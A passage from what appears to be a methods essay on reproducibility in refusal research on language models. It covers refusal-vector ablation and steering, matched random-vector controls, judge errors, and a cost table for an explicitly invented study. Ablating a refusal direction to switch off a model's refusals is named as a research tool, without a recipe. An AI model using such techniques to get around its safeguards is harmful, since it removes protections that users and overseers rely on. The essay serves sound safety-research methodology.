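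Agents would be most useful for refusal research if they had the full settings and per-prompt results. They could first reproduce the original numbers and then change one thing at a time, such as the model, the prompts or the judge. That would separate the kinds of replication that most small reruns mix together.

### Objections

Researchers usually worry first about computing time. The invented study needs about 53,000 answers, of which 46,800 come from the random vectors. If answers average 250 tokens and one graphics processor generates 1,000 tokens per second, producing them all takes less than four hours. Much larger models could take days. For small models, human labelling takes longer than computing. Labelling 100 answers from each of three conditions (unsteered, steered and random) in six models, at a minute each, takes 30 hours.

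Publishing the answers can also do harm, since some contain usable instructions. Labels are much safer to release and are enough for paired tests and for combining studies, but nobody can apply a new judge without the text. Releasing only the harmless answers doesn't solve this, because the disputed labels are often on the answers a team would withhold. Giving other researchers controlled access is a reasonable compromise. Publishing a refusal vector for an open model adds little risk, because anyone with the model can compute one, but this isn't true of a model whose weights are private.

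Strict requirements could discourage exploratory work on a single model, which is how many findings begin. A small team should be free to publish an odd result from one model without testing 39 random vectors, provided it reports what it tried and limits its claim to that model. Joshi and colleagues similarly say that their own checklist should not raise barriers to publication.

The most serious objection is that researchers may fill in a checklist without thinking. Leung's random vector would have met a requirement for a matched control because it had the same length as the real one, although length makes no difference to ablation. Checklists can also be ambiguous. Joshi and colleagues rank "encodes" as the highest level of claim in their coding guide but the lowest in their checklist. Lin and Liu's two coders agreed poorly on whether papers disclosed their assumptions, with a kappa of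 0.26.

Automating the check may make this worse. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model checks whether a written explanation contains evidence for each item on a list. Such a tool can catch omissions, but a paper could pass by describing a poor control well. Raw results are more useful than a completed checklist because other researchers can test them in ways the original team didn't think of.

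### Which practices to adopt first

The table ranks the practices by how much they reveal for their cost, using the invented study to estimate the extra work.

| Practice | Extra work | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Baselines, exact settings and a list of models fixed in advance | 1,200 answers | Whether the intervention changed anything, and how to repeat it |
| 2. A label for every prompt and condition | One file | Chance results, and changes that cancel out in the average |
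| 3. Three further steering strengths | 3,600 answers | Saturation, lucky settings and broken text |
| 4. Matched random vectors | 46,800 answers | Effects that any vector would have |
| 5. A second judge and human labels from each condition | About 30 hours of labelling | Judge errors that change with steering |
| 6. Five more model families | Five sixths of all the work above | How far the finding holds on other models |

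The first two practices take so little effort that there is no good reason to omit them, even from an exploratory study. Testing more model families comes last only because of the effort involved, since it is the only practice that can support a claim about untested models.

The order of these checks also depends on the claim. If ablation cuts refusal by 90 points, a random vector is unlikely to produce the same drop, so testing more model families is more useful. If an added vector cuts refusal by 10 points, comparisons with random vectors and human labels should come first, because general disturbance to the model or a biased judge could account for the whole effect.
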